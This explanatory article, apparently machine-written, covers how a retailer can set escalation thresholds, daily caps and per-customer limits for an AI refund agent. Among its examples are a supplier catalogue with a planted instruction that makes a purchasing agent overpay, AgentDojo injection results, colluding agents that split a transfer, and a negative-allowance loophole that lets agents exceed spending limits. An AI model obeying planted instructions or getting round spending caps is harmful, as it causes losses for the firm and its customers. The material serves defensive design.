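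Bachar and colleagues also report that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38, a saving of 71%. This overstates the saving because their formula adds the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, so it counts each avoided error twice. Counting only the cost of reviews and missed errors gives about $219 for the simple method and $123 for the new one. Trusting the model on every case, with no review, would have cost $127. By this calculation, the new method saved about 3% compared with no review, while the simple method cost much more.

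This is because, when a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalation breaks even only if 64% of the escalated cases are wrong, even with perfect reviewers. About 68% of the cases the new method escalated were wrong, compared with 31% for the simple method. Escalation is much easier to justify for the retailer's sofa, because a $4 review costs less than half a percent of a $900 mistake.

Elkan warned about this kind of accounting in 2001. His example is a widely used set of German credit data, whose cost table assigns a cost of zero to refusing a bad borrower and a cost of one to refusing a good one. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, since it lends nothing, so the table doesn't measure all its costs from the same starting point. Elkan recommends measuring every cost from the firm's position before the decision. The retailer can do this by counting only money paid out wrongly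 and money spent on reviews. It shouldn't then subtract the payments it prevented, because the total for wrong payments already excludes them.

The reduction in reviews also varied by model and material. On a set of short videos, escalations for GPT-4o mini fell only from 107 to 80, and two open-weight models showed little or no saving. These models are older and mostly small, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to a current refund agent. Bachar and colleagues note that they used the same fixed penalty for every error, though real errors differ in severity. A refund desk can estimate severity more easily because each proposal states most of what a mistake would cost.

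### Errors that rise with value

The $250 figure is based on the assumption that the agent is wrong equally often at every amount. Fraud makes this doubtful, since someone forging a receipt has more to gain from a $900 claim than from a $25 one.

Suppose the retailer's error rate is 1% up to $50, 2% up to $200, 4% up to $1,000 and 8% above that. For refunds between $50 and $200, the break-even is still $250, so none of them are worth reviewing. For refunds between $200 and $1,000, the break-even drops to $125, so all of them are worth reviewing. The right threshold is therefore $200, where the error rate jumps. This threshold saves about $20,300 a month compared with no review, whereas the saving is about $5,000 when the error rate is a flat 2%.

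The formula should use the error rate for refunds near the threshold, not the average for all refunds. If a retailer with these error rates audited a random sample of all its refunds, it would find an average error rate of about 1.4%, because 14,000 of the 20,000 are small and mostly free of errors. The formula would then give a threshold of $352, and refunds between $200 and $352 would be paid without review, even though a $4 review of each would save between $6.40 and $11.26.

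Fraudsters can also respond to the threshold. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) describe a system Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. They expect fraudulent orders to gather just under the line where investigation begins. If that happens at the refund desk, the error rate rises just below $200 and lowers the break-even point, and the fraud may move down with it.

### Delays and wrongful refusals

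Reviews also make honest customers wait. When the retailer holds 1,000 refunds a month, the reviewers stop 16 wrong payments but delay 980 valid refunds. The formula includes the 16 stopped payments but not the delays.

Butler and colleagues think it is a serious mistake to decide which orders to investigate by multiplying an order's price by its probability of fraud, because the company would then investigate almost every expensive item and delay good customers. Their formula adds the cost of the investigation, the profit margin, and the "friction" of investigating an honest customer, such as a coupon or lost future business. They also assume that an investigated order earns no profit, even if the customer was honest. In their example, which uses a 10% margin, any order with a probability of fraud below 10% goes through, whatever its price.

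The retailer has no profit margin to lose on a refund, so its adjustment is simpler. Each dollar of delay cost per valid refund adds about $61 to the break-even. If a two-day wait costs the retailer $2 in complaints and lost goodwill, the threshold should rise from $250 to about $370. Counting the customer's inconvenience would raise it further, though some of that inconvenience depends on the length of the queue rather than on the threshold.

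Reviewers can also reject valid claims, which raises the break-even by an amount that depends on whose losses the retailer counts. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the valid refunds they check. Elkan, in an example about card transactions, puts the cost of refusing an honest customer at $20 because it annoys them. At $20 per wrong rejection, the retailer's break-even rises only slightly, to $262. But a customer wrongly denied a $900 refund loses $900. If the retailer counts the customer's loss in full, as it counts its own when it pays a false claim, the break-even rises to about $645. On that basis, review would do more harm than good at every amount if reviewers wrongly rejected more than about 1.6% of valid claims.

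*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar result by looking at how often the reviewer is right overall. For the retailer, its rule makes review worthwhile for refunds above $400 if the reviewer is right 99% of the time. If the reviewer is right only 98% of the time, the same rate as the agent, review is not worthwhile for a refund of any size.

Wrongful refusals by the agent push in the opposite direction. The payment gate can't catch them, so the retailer could set a separate limit above which refusals also go to a reviewer. If 5% of the agent's refusals were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those, the formula would set that limit at $100. A firm that counts only its own money would have little reason to set one, since a wrongful refusal costs it little unless the customer complains or leaves.

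### What an average leaves out

A wrong payment can cost more than its amount. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* lists further fraud on the same card and damage to the company's reputation among the costs of missing a fraudulent transaction, and says these costs are hard to estimate. In the retailer's formula, each dollar of extra loss per wrong payment lowers the threshold by a dollar, so an average extra loss of $50 would lower it from $250 to $200.

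But an average of $50 could come from $50 of extra work after every wrong payment, or from one wrong payment in 10,000 revealing a weakness that a criminal group then exploits for $500,000. Without any reviews, the retailer makes 400 wrong payments a month, so it could expect such a loss about once every two years. Both cases average $20,000 a month, and the formula gives the same threshold for both. A large retailer might not care which one it faces, but a small one could absorb $20,000 every month and still go bankrupt from a single loss of $500,000, so it has reason to set its limit below $200. How far below depends on how large a loss the firm could survive and how much risk of a larger one it will accept, neither of which the formula includes.

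Estimates of rare losses are also the least reliable numbers in the calculation. The retailer could run its agent for a year without seeing the $500,000 loss and conclude that the extra cost of an error is zero. This would move the threshold back up to $250, and the year of data would make the calculation look better supported than before.

A related problem arises when reviews become more expensive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling while the cost of checking it rises, since checking needs scarce experts and the results of a decision can take a long time to appear. Firms then have a strong incentive to deploy agents without checking their work, and hidden risks build up. The break-even formula would justify each reduction in checking. If the cost of a review rose from $4 to $16, the threshold would rise to $1,000, and 900 more refunds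 a month would go out unreviewed.

The formula doesn't include the number of refunds. If the retailer grew to 200,000 requests a month with the same mix of amounts, wrong payments at its current $200 limit would rise from $19,240 a month to $192,400. The break-even would still be $250, so the calculation would give no reason to change the limit.

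## Thresholds based on exposure and thresholds based on convenience

If the retailer grew tenfold, the formula would still produce the same limit, but the refund team would have a strong reason to raise it. With a $200 limit, the team would have 10,000 refunds to review each month instead of 1,000. If the retailer hired nobody, the obvious way to clear the queue would be to raise the limit to $1,000, which would cut reviews back to 1,000. The agent would then pay every refund between $200 and $1,000 without review, although these refunds would be no safer than before.

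An exposure-based threshold comes from an estimate of possible loss, and its owner changes it when that estimate changes. A convenience-based threshold comes from staffing, speed, habit or a software default. The number alone doesn't show which kind it is. One retailer might set a $200 limit after auditing its refunds and calculating the break-even point, while another might have the same limit because a developer copied the $200 from a sample in Google's payment protocol.

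### What would make the owner change the number

One test is to ask a limit's owner what would make them change it. If they would lower it because an audit found twice as many wrong payments, the threshold is based on exposure. If they would change it because the queue had reached three days or a reviewer was leaving, it is based on convenience. A limit that nobody expects to change, because it is a round number or came with the software, is also based on convenience.

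The answers need some interpretation. Staffing also affects an exposure-based threshold, because the break-even formula includes the cost of a review, and a round number may be a rounded calculation. A follow-up question can test whether the limit would change if losses doubled and staffing stayed the same. Few managers will admit that it wouldn't, so the limit's history is better evidence than the owner's answer. If the retailer raises its limit every December, when the queue is longest, but left it alone after a wave of forged receipts, the limit is convenience-based even if the policy calls it a risk control.

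Suppose the manager of the refund desk has time for 100 reviews a month. Each month, 100 requests are above $1,000, so the manager sets the limit there. Wrong payments come to $25,000 a month, compared with $19,240 under the $200 limit. The retailer saves $3,600 on reviews but loses $5,760 more in wrong payments, so the higher limit costs it a net $2,160 a month.

The manager might reasonably accept that cost. The bigger problem is that a manager who watches only the queue would see no reason to change the limit if the agent got worse. If the agent's error rate doubled to 4%, wrong payments would double to $50,000 a month and the break-even would fall to $125, but the queue would still contain 100 cases. Reviewers would stop about three wrong payments a month instead of about two, which looks like ordinary variation, while the number of wrong payments going out without a review would rise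 from about 400 to about 800.

### What exposure includes besides the sum

These totals count only the money the retailer pays out wrongly. Exposure also includes what customers and others could lose, and it depends on how often an error repeats and how long it goes unnoticed. IMDA lists factors that make an agent's mistakes more damaging, such as how much error is acceptable in that type of work, whether the agent can access sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions, but the list doesn't include transaction size.

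An action that is easy to undo in software can still be hard to reverse in practice. IMDA gives the example of a change that triggers later obligations, such as a contract or a sale. If the retailer's agent approves a refund for the sofa and also books a courier to collect it, the retailer still has to pay the courier after cancelling the refund.

How long an error goes undetected can matter more than the size of each payment. Suppose the agent misreads the return window and wrongly pays ten $40 refunds a day. The retailer loses $400 if someone notices after one day, but $36,000 if the error continues until an audit 90 days later. Because the gate checks each $40 refund separately, only a cumulative limit would stop them.

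Legal liability can change a firm's exposure even when the payments stay the same. Under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation (PSR), a payment provider will have to refund the full amount if a fraudster impersonates it to one of its customers, as long as the customer promptly reports the fraud to the provider and the police, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). This right doesn't cover investment or romance scams, so a provider could lose €300 on one fraud and nothing on another of the same size. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that a provider that refuses a refund because of the customer's own fraud or gross negligence will have to prove that fraud or negligence.

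Harm to the customer also depends on more than the amount. Wrongly refusing a $60 refund may only annoy one customer but leave another without money for a week's food. The refusal may also come with an accusation of fraud, which can hurt more than losing the money.

The last component is precedent. Suppose the agent refunds a $30 shirt two months after the return deadline and tells the customer that the retailer makes exceptions for loyal shoppers. The customer posts the message online, and hundreds of others ask for the same treatment. The retailer can refuse them, but it has to explain why its written promise applied to only one person.

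These components can outweigh the amount paid out. Suppose a customer asks for a $20 refund because a phone charger overheated and burned a child's hand. Reviewing a $20 refund costs $4 and prevents an average of only 32 cents in wrong payments. But the charger may be defective, and other customers may own the same model. If one such report in 1,000 pointed to a defect that would cost the retailer $50,000 in injury claims, and reviewers recognised 80% of those defects, each review would save an average of $40. Even if the refund is valid, the review is worthwhile because a person can stop sales of the charger.

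By contrast, a $2,000 refund for a returned television may not need a review. The agent has little left to get wrong, because the warehouse has the television, an employee has checked its serial number and condition, and the money will go back to the original card. If the agent's error rate on such refunds were 0.1%, a review would save $1.60 on average and would break even at a refund of $5,000. EU payment rules make a similar exception. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) treats transfers between a person's own accounts at the same provider as low risk, without mentioning an amount.

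A single dollar limit gets both of these cases wrong. The retailer could improve it by adding rules for particular kinds of claim, such as sending every injury report to a person and setting a higher limit for inspected returns.

Estimating exposure also requires records that connect losses to the agent, and these may not exist. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports that confirmed AI claims understate exposure because losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and officers', and liability insurance. The retailer could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Its finance team might record a duplicate refund as a payment error, the resulting complaint as customer service, and a settlement as a legal cost. If nobody links all three to the agent, the retailer will think the limit is safer than it is.

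### A limit tied to the fraud rate

EU rules for online payments include an exposure-based threshold with published numbers. Payers normally have to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. This requirement, called strong customer authentication, reduces fraud but adds a step to each purchase. According to Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), critics of an earlier draft of the rules complained that up to 70% of online transactions would need the extra step. A later draft exempted low-risk payments, based on what the rules call transaction risk analysis.

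Convenience is a large part of why the exemption exists. The European Commission says that security has to be balanced against user-friendliness. A separate exemption for unattended terminals exists partly to prevent queues and accidents at toll gates.

However, the size of the exemption depends on fraud. Under the European Commission's Article 18, a payment provider, such as a bank, may skip strong authentication only if all of these are true:

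- The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate.
- The payment is no larger than the limit that goes with that rate.
- A real-time check finds no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware, an abnormal location or a known fraud pattern.

The first two reference rates for online card payments are from *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, an official answer from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the rules. The third is from *PSD2 and EU Open Banking*, a secondary guide by knowledgelib.

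| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate allowed | Limit × rate |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The last column is the average fraud loss on a payment right at the limit, if such payments were as risky as the provider's card payments overall. The first two values in that column are nearly equal, so a provider that wants to exempt payments 2.5 times as large must cut its fraud rate by slightly more than half. The same trade-off applies in the retailer's formula, where the break-even limit multiplied by the error rate always equals the review cost divided by the catch rate, which is $5. If authentication stopped all fraud, the first two EU limits would be the break-even points for a check costing 13 to 15 cents, including the sales lost when buyers gave up.

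The third product doesn't fit this pattern. To keep the average loss at €0.15, a €500 limit would need a fraud rate of 0.03%, but the rule requires 0.01%. One explanation is that regulators mind a €500 fraud more than five frauds of €100. The European Commission says the fraud rate at the exemption's maximum value should be very low, but it doesn't derive the numbers by multiplying limits by fraud rates.

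The products also don't predict the loss on an exempt payment. Under the EBA's answer, a provider must calculate one fraud rate for all its online card payments, including those with strong authentication, rather than a separate rate for each range of amounts. Suppose a provider handles €90 million in payments under €100, with a fraud rate of 0.12%, and €10 million in payments between €250 and €500, with a rate of 0.005%. Its overall rate is about 0.11%, so it can exempt only payments up to €100, even though its larger payments have a lower fraud rate. A separate rate for each range would be closer to the break-even calculation, which depends on the error rate near the limit. A single rate is easier for a regulator to check, and in this example it makes the limit too cautious.

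Providers can also lose the exemption. Article 20 of the regulation, *Cessation of exemptions based on transaction risk analysis*, requires a provider whose fraud rate rises above the reference rate to report this to its regulator immediately and explain how it will lower the rate. If the rate stays above the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the provider must immediately stop using the exemption in the affected range. It can resume using the exemption after one quarter at or below the reference rate, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence.

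For example, a provider with a fraud rate of 0.05% can exempt card payments up to €250. If the rate rises to 0.08%, the provider has to report it, and after a second quarter at that level it loses the exemption for payments between €100 and €250. It keeps the exemption up to €100 because 0.08% is still below the 0.13% limit for those payments. This passes the test for an exposure-based threshold, since the limit changes with the fraud rate and not with the length of the queue at the provider's help desk.

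The retailer could adopt a similar scale, using its own break-even formula:

| Audited error rate | Largest refund the agent may pay alone |
|---|---|
| 0.5% or less | $1,000 |
| 1% or less | $500 |
| 2% or less | $250 |
| 5% or less | $100 |

The retailer might also copy the two-quarter rule, because a small audit can mislead. If the true error rate is 2%, an audit of 200 refunds should find about four mistakes, but roughly one such audit in nine would find seven or more. Lowering the limit after every bad sample would cause unnecessary reviews. But under the two-quarter rule, a real deterioration could continue for six months while the agent pays thousands of refunds a week. Reporting the first breach immediately, as the EU requires, lets the retailer investigate sooner.

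The limits and fraud rates could change because the EU is replacing these payment rules. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the PSR in October 2026, and the European Parliament's economic committee has since approved its recommendations. The Paypers gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the full Parliament's vote. If the law passes and the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, most of the new payment rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. The EBA will also write new technical standards, which Morrison Foerster expects to shape the detailed requirements (*PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, 2026).

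### How Dayos, Allianz and Meta limit their systems

Few companies explain how they chose a limit for an AI agent, but Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's case study, gives more detail than most. Its agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, and a mistake on these would be minor and fully reversible. Another 30% need an engineer's approval because a mistake would be moderately severe and only partly reversible. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, where a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse.

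The employee who raised a minor ticket either confirms the agent's solution or objects to it. Dayos plans to reconsider its ban on some of the severe tickets as its safeguards improve and are shown to work in real use, which is an exposure-based reason to change a limit.

Dayos also scores whether a person could realistically review each step. If nobody can check an action properly, a cautious firm might bar the agent from taking it, while a firm short of engineers might let the agent act alone. IMDA doesn't say in its account how the answer affects the score.

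The minor tickets include password resets, and Dayos's claim that mistakes there cause no lasting damage seems too strong. An engineer can reset a password again in a minute, but an impostor who got the first reset could copy confidential files before anyone noticed. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help when the user is the impostor, and Dayos audits only a sample of these tickets every two weeks. IMDA reports that the agent saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence costs, but it gives no error or loss figures that would show whether the tickets are grouped correctly.

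The insurer Allianz sets a monetary limit for Project Nemo, which started in Australia in July 2025 and handles claims for food that spoiled when severe weather cut off the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the limit as AUD 500 and describes seven specialised agents. Five of them plan the work, protect the data, check the policy, look for a matching weather event and look for fraud. The sixth calculates the payment, and the seventh summarises the case for an employee, who decides whether to pay. In Allianz's example, a claim for AUD 250 reaches this human review in less than five minutes.

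The AUD 500 limit therefore determines which claims the agents may prepare. It isn't an escalation threshold, because an employee decides whether to pay even the smallest claim, and Allianz says that payout decisions are "never automated". A later Allianz page, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, last updated in March 2026, says only that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. That is compatible with the earlier description, but it would also fit a system that pays valid claims without a person. Such a system could be sensible, since wrongly refusing AUD 250 to someone who has just been through a storm may do more harm than wrongly paying it. Allianz already does something similar with pet insurance in Germany, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025.

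Allianz's reasons for automating food claims are mostly speed and workload. The claims are simple and frequent, and many arrive after a storm, when staff are busy with damaged homes. According to the March page, the maximum payout requested is AUD 500 in 95% of cases, so the limit covers nearly all of them. Allianz doesn't publish an estimate of losses that would support AUD 500 over, for example, AUD 300 or AUD 800. By the test, the limit looks convenience-based, although the small amounts also limit the loss from each mistake.

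They don't necessarily keep the total small. If the agents wrongly matched 5,000 claims of AUD 250 to a storm that hadn't reached those homes, the total would be AUD 1.25 million. The employee's decision is the main protection against this, so it matters whether employees still examine each claim at the busiest times. Allianz compares the system's outputs with actual claim outcomes to find deviations early, which could give it the data for an exposure-based limit.

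The published results are about speed. In the first account, Allianz reports an 80% reduction in processing and settlement time, and in the second, a fall from about seven days to less than one. Allianz Australia (2026) said more cautiously in April that the system has the potential to cut average times by around 80%. None of the three accounts gives the share of claims the system assessed wrongly.

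Meta's system for detecting hijacked advertising accounts makes most decisions automatically and uses no monetary limit. Meta keeps a human reviewer only for some managed accounts, where a false alarm would do the most damage to a real business. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that investigates an account, for example by checking whether its adverts have suddenly changed language or link to a new website. A separate stage of learned rules and a statistical model then decides whether someone has taken over the account.

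The test results show why false alarms are a concern. Palma and colleagues compared the methods on 397 difficult accounts, using experts' verdicts as the correct answers. The last row below is calculated from the published accuracy rates of trained but non-expert reviewers:

| Who decides | Hijacked accounts caught, out of 50 | Legitimate accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46 | 138 |
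| Agent with separate decision stage | 33 | 41 |
| Human reviewers | 26 | 25 |

Adding the decision stage avoids 97 false alarms but misses 13 more hijacked accounts, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs less than about 7.5 times as much as a false alarm. Using a human reviewer instead of the full system avoids another 16 false alarms but misses another seven hijacked accounts, which is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than about 2.3 times as much. It therefore makes sense to save the reviewers for accounts where false alarms are unusually expensive. The evidence for this is thin because the sample is small and the overall difference between the system and the reviewers wasn't statistically significant.

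Whether Meta's rule is exposure-based depends on whose exposure counts. Palma and colleagues don't define managed accounts. If they are mainly large advertisers, a mistake costs them more in total, and probably costs Meta more too. A bakery that gets most of its orders through adverts might lose less money but come closer to going out of business. The same question arises if the retailer gives its best customers a human review and leaves everyone else to the agent.

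### The case for convenience

Review capacity is a real constraint, so a manager has a serious argument for setting the limit by the length of the queue. With time for 100 reviews a month and a $200 limit, the refund desk would fall behind by 900 cases every month. After three months, 2,700 customers would be waiting for their money, unless the overloaded reviewers had started approving refunds without reading them. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical at scale. If the retailer can review only 100 refunds a month, and the agent is wrong equally often at every amount, it is best to review the 100 largest, which makes $1,000 the right limit for this team.

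Round numbers also have advantages. Staff can remember a $200 limit, explain it to a customer, and notice when someone has entered $2,000 in the settings by mistake. These advantages mattered more when clerks applied the limit themselves, since software can apply $237 as easily as $200, but people still have to audit the escalation check.

Convenient, faster payments can also benefit customers. A family whose refrigerator has gone warm in a power cut needs the money today, and paying them sooner reduces the harm. The break-even calculation can account for this by including a cost for delay. The length of the retailer's queue is a poor substitute for that cost, because it measures how busy the staff are, not how much waiting harms customers.

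None of this requires the retailer to present a staffing limit as a judgement about risk. It can calculate the limit that expected losses support, state its review capacity as a separate constraint, and record what the difference costs:

```
Limit supported by expected loss:  $200 (break-even $250, rounded)
Limit in force:                    $1,000
Reason for the difference:         staff for only 100 reviews a month
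Extra wrong payments:              $5,760 a month
Saving on reviews:                 $3,600 a month
Net cost of the constraint:        $2,160 a month
```

With this record, the finance director can decide whether to hire someone. At five minutes each, the 900 missing reviews would take 75 hours a month, or about half a full-time job. The director may still decide against hiring, perhaps because recruitment is slow or the agent is due for an upgrade, but will know how much that decision costs. If an audit later found an error rate of 4%, the net cost would rise to $7,920 a month, and the retailer would have a reason to reconsider even if the queue had not grown.

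## Repeated and split transactions below the threshold

However the retailer set its $200 limit, the gate checks each refund against it separately. If a fault in the agent, or a gang with forged photographs, produces 1,000 refunds of $199 in a day, they all pass the gate and the retailer pays out $199,000 without any review.

### The most the retailer can lose

With only a value threshold, unreviewed losses can't exceed the threshold multiplied by the number of cases. For the retailer's 19,000 ordinary unreviewed refunds, that limit is $3.8 million a month. The retailer expects to lose only $17,000 on them, because most are far below the $200 threshold and 98% are right, but an attack or a new fault can change both conditions. The retailer also can't control the number of cases, since customers can always send more claims.

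A cumulative limit caps the total that the agent may pay without review. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that buy access to online services, has the simplest version. It adds each new payment to the day's spending and blocks the payment if the sum is above the daily budget. The retailer's gate would instead hold the refund for a person to review.

The retailer's ordinary unreviewed refunds come to about $28,000 a day, so a $40,000 daily cap leaves $12,000 of headroom. Unreviewed losses now have two ceilings, and the lower one applies:

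```
threshold × number of cases
daily cap × days until someone notices
```

If the attack starts just after midnight, the first 201 refunds pass, for a total of $39,999, and the gate holds the other 799. If it starts late in the evening, after the day's ordinary refunds, only 60 pass, for $11,940. Reaching the cap should also alert someone, so that the attack is limited to one day. If nobody responds and the cap resets every midnight, the gang can resubmit its claims and collect the full $199,000 within five days.

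A patient fraudster can also take the full headroom of $12,000 a day without reaching the cap, or $360,000 in a month. A lower cap would reduce this but hold more valid refunds on busy days. If refunds doubled to $56,000 a day after Christmas, even the $40,000 cap would hold about 360 refunds a day, which would take 30 hours to review at five minutes each. The retailer would probably raise the cap for the season.

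A weekly cap can be tighter because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. An ordinary week totals about $198,000. The patient fraudster would reach a weekly cap of $220,000 on the sixth day, after taking about $65,000.

Smaller losses are hard to notice in totals this large. The $400 a day lost to a misread return window would barely change either total. The retailer could catch that loss with a separate cap on refunds for late returns, where an extra $400 a day would stand out.

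### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates this problem for a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates up to $250,000 of unrecovered loss in a trading day. Normally the agents buy independently, but in the simulation a price alert makes buying attractive to all of them at once.

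The company exceeded its loss tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, even though every order passed its individual checks. The same checks were safe with ten agents, but with a thousand the loss reached 48 times the tolerance, because each added agent had its own allowance while the company's tolerance stayed the same.

A shared budget kept the loss within the tolerance in every run. It counted 52% of each order's value, a cautious estimate of what the company couldn't recover, and blocked any order that would take the total over $250,000. When colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the separate checks let all of it through, while the budget let through only $459,000, however small the pieces were.

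Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. When losses were reported instantly, it stopped the agents at 1.03 times the tolerance. When reports were delayed, it stopped them at 2.2 times the tolerance, because the orders it should have prevented had already gone out. The retailer's gate should therefore add up refunds before paying them, instead of waiting for finance to report losses.

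The shared budget let through only 14% of the orders in the burst, and once those orders had used it up, routine orders had to wait until it reset. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but the loss then exceeded the tolerance in a third of the runs.

The orders were simulated, and the loss estimates were accurate by construction. When the price alert also made losses harder to recover, the budget failed in 59% of runs because its charges were too low. A cap on the full amount paid, like the retailer's, doesn't depend on loss estimates, though it lets through less of the useful business.

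Tests of real models give some support to the assumption that agents act together. In AgentDojo, a public security test, a malicious instruction planted in shared material led agents working on different tasks to take the same outside action in, on average, 84% of the runs where they encountered it.

### Limits per customer, account, agent and period

A cap on the whole refund desk can't tell one customer's 60 claims from 60 customers' claims. Narrower totals can, and each catches a different failure. The limits below are invented, and the retailer is assumed to run five copies of its agent:

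| What the gate adds up | Limit | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to one customer in 30 days | $400 | A claim split into pieces | A fraudster with many customer accounts |
| Refunds to one card or bank account in 30 days | $600 | Many customer accounts paid into one place | A different bank account for each claim |
| Refunds by one copy of the agent in a day | $10,000 | One copy that a customer has manipulated | A fault that all the copies share |
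| All refunds in a day | $40,000 | A sudden burst | A steady drain below the cap |
| All refunds in a week | $220,000 | That steady drain | A leak of a few hundred dollars a day |

Suppose a customer wants to claim $597 for a dining set and knows that large claims go to a reviewer. The customer instead files three $199 claims, for the table, the bench and the chairs, a few days apart. The first two bring the customer's 30-day total to $398. The third would bring it to $597, above the $400 limit, so the gate holds the third claim.

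By then the retailer has already paid $398. If the gate also applied the $200 limit to the total of all claims on the same order, it would hold the second claim and the retailer would have paid only $199. The 30 days should run back from the date of each claim, because with calendar months a customer could collect $398 on 31 January and another $398 the next day.

The reviewer needs to see all three claims together, because the third looks like an ordinary $199 refund on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes violations that are visible in the proposed action from those that a person can recognise only by relating the action to earlier events. Highlighting the payment's recipient helps only with the first kind.

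For a purchasing agent, the counterparty is the supplier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a manufacturer's agent that may spend up to INR 50,000 per order. A supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and pays that supplier 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. If every order were close to the limit, the manufacturer would overpay by about INR 333,000. A monthly limit of INR 300,000 per supplier would stop the orders after the sixth.

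A monthly total can also cover a whole category of spending. *Provable Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month on approved cloud services, so it can make only five payments of the maximum size each month.

An agent that can start other agents can get around a per-agent limit. An agent with a $10,000 allowance could start ten helpers, and if each received its own $10,000, the total would be $110,000. *Concordat* (2026) describes agent-coordination software that prevents this by deducting each helper's allowance from its parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so giving a helper minus $5,000 would have raised the parent's allowance to $15,000. A later version fixed this.

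Each transaction must also satisfy every limit. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agent payments, lets an agent have several policies and allows a payment if any one of them permits it. That works for separate permissions, such as paying one supplier up to $100, but at the refund desk a refund would only have to meet the most generous limit.

Refunds that arrive together can also push the total over the daily limit. If the day's total is $39,850 and the gate checks two $150 refunds at the same instant, each appears to fit, and the total ends at $40,150. With many copies of an agent, the excess could be much larger. The usual solution, which *AESP* adopts, is to reserve the money before making the payment and release the reservation only if the payment doesn't go out.

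### How people respond to a threshold

People split transactions to stay below thresholds long before AI agents existed. According to *Structured Cash Deposits and Criminal Tax Exposure Under Federal Law*, a guide by the law firm Klasing Associates, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they must add up the deposits they know one person made in a business day. People can still stay under the limit by spreading deposits over several days. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, gives the example of repeated deposits of $9,900. Breaking up transactions to avoid the report is called structuring, and it is a crime.

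FinCEN describes a limousine company owner who made about 15 cash deposits totaling about $140,000 in five months of 2007. All but two were between $9,000 and $9,900, and none reached $10,000. The court convicted him over one transaction and acquitted him of another structuring charge.

Studies of public procurement can show how common this behaviour is, which a single case can't, because governments record thousands of contracts on both sides of a limit. If nobody were responding to the limit, the number of contracts should change smoothly around it. An unusually large number just below it, which economists call bunching, suggests that buyers are adjusting the values.

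From July 2006, a Czech reform let officials choose which companies to invite to bid on contracts below certain values, as long as they invited at least five. In *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, Palguta and Pertold (2015) compared contract values before and after the reform, using more than 45,000 procurements from 2005 to 2010. In their draft, the number of contracts within CZK 250,000 below the new limits rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The limits for construction stayed the same while prices changed, and contracts continued to cluster at the limit.

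Saving paperwork could explain some of this. But firms with anonymous owners were three times as likely to win the contracts just below the limit, which looks more like favouritism. The published version, *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017), also reports bunching and a threefold increase.

Colombia's procurement limits depend on a public body's budget and rise every January with the minimum wage, while the round numbers that people like to use stay the same. *Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) matched about 512,000 procurements to the limit that applied to each buyer that year. It found 49,631 more procurements just below the small-purchase limit than expected from a smooth pattern. This excess made up 86% of all procurements within 5% below the limit, and it moved with the limit each January. There was no such excess at the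 higher limit for consulting contracts, which follow the same procedure on both sides of it.

Buyers can get below a limit by splitting a purchase or shaving its value. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, give the example of a $7,250 purchase and a limit of $7,112. The buyer can estimate the value at $6,900 or make two purchases of $4,000. To find splits, they looked for contracts from the same buyer that were issued within seven days of each other, were of the same type, and had similar values and durations. They found mostly shaving at the lower Colombian limit, while splitting was more prominent at the higher one. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also found that splitting explained little of the clustering of contracts below the lower limit, though their test could miss splits far apart in time or filed under different products.

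Shaving should worry the retailer less than splitting. A customer who is owed $210 and accepts $199 to avoid a wait saves the retailer $11 plus the $4 cost of a review. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm from manipulation at the lower limit. In a study of Italian public works, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found mixed effects on prices and some benefits in other outcomes.

However, a transaction's value may rise after approval. In Colombia, 46% of the contracts that buyers had kept just below the higher limit later exceeded it, because the law allows additions after the award. The refund desk would have the same weakness if the agent could pay $199 and add a $100 goodwill credit the next day, so the gate should count both amounts towards the limit.

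Refunds would probably bunch less than the purchases in the procurement studies. Officials know the legal limits and estimate the values themselves, whereas the retailer's gate calculates each refund from the order record. But customers still choose what to buy and return, and a fraudster can choose items that cost $199.

### Purchases that add up to something nobody approved

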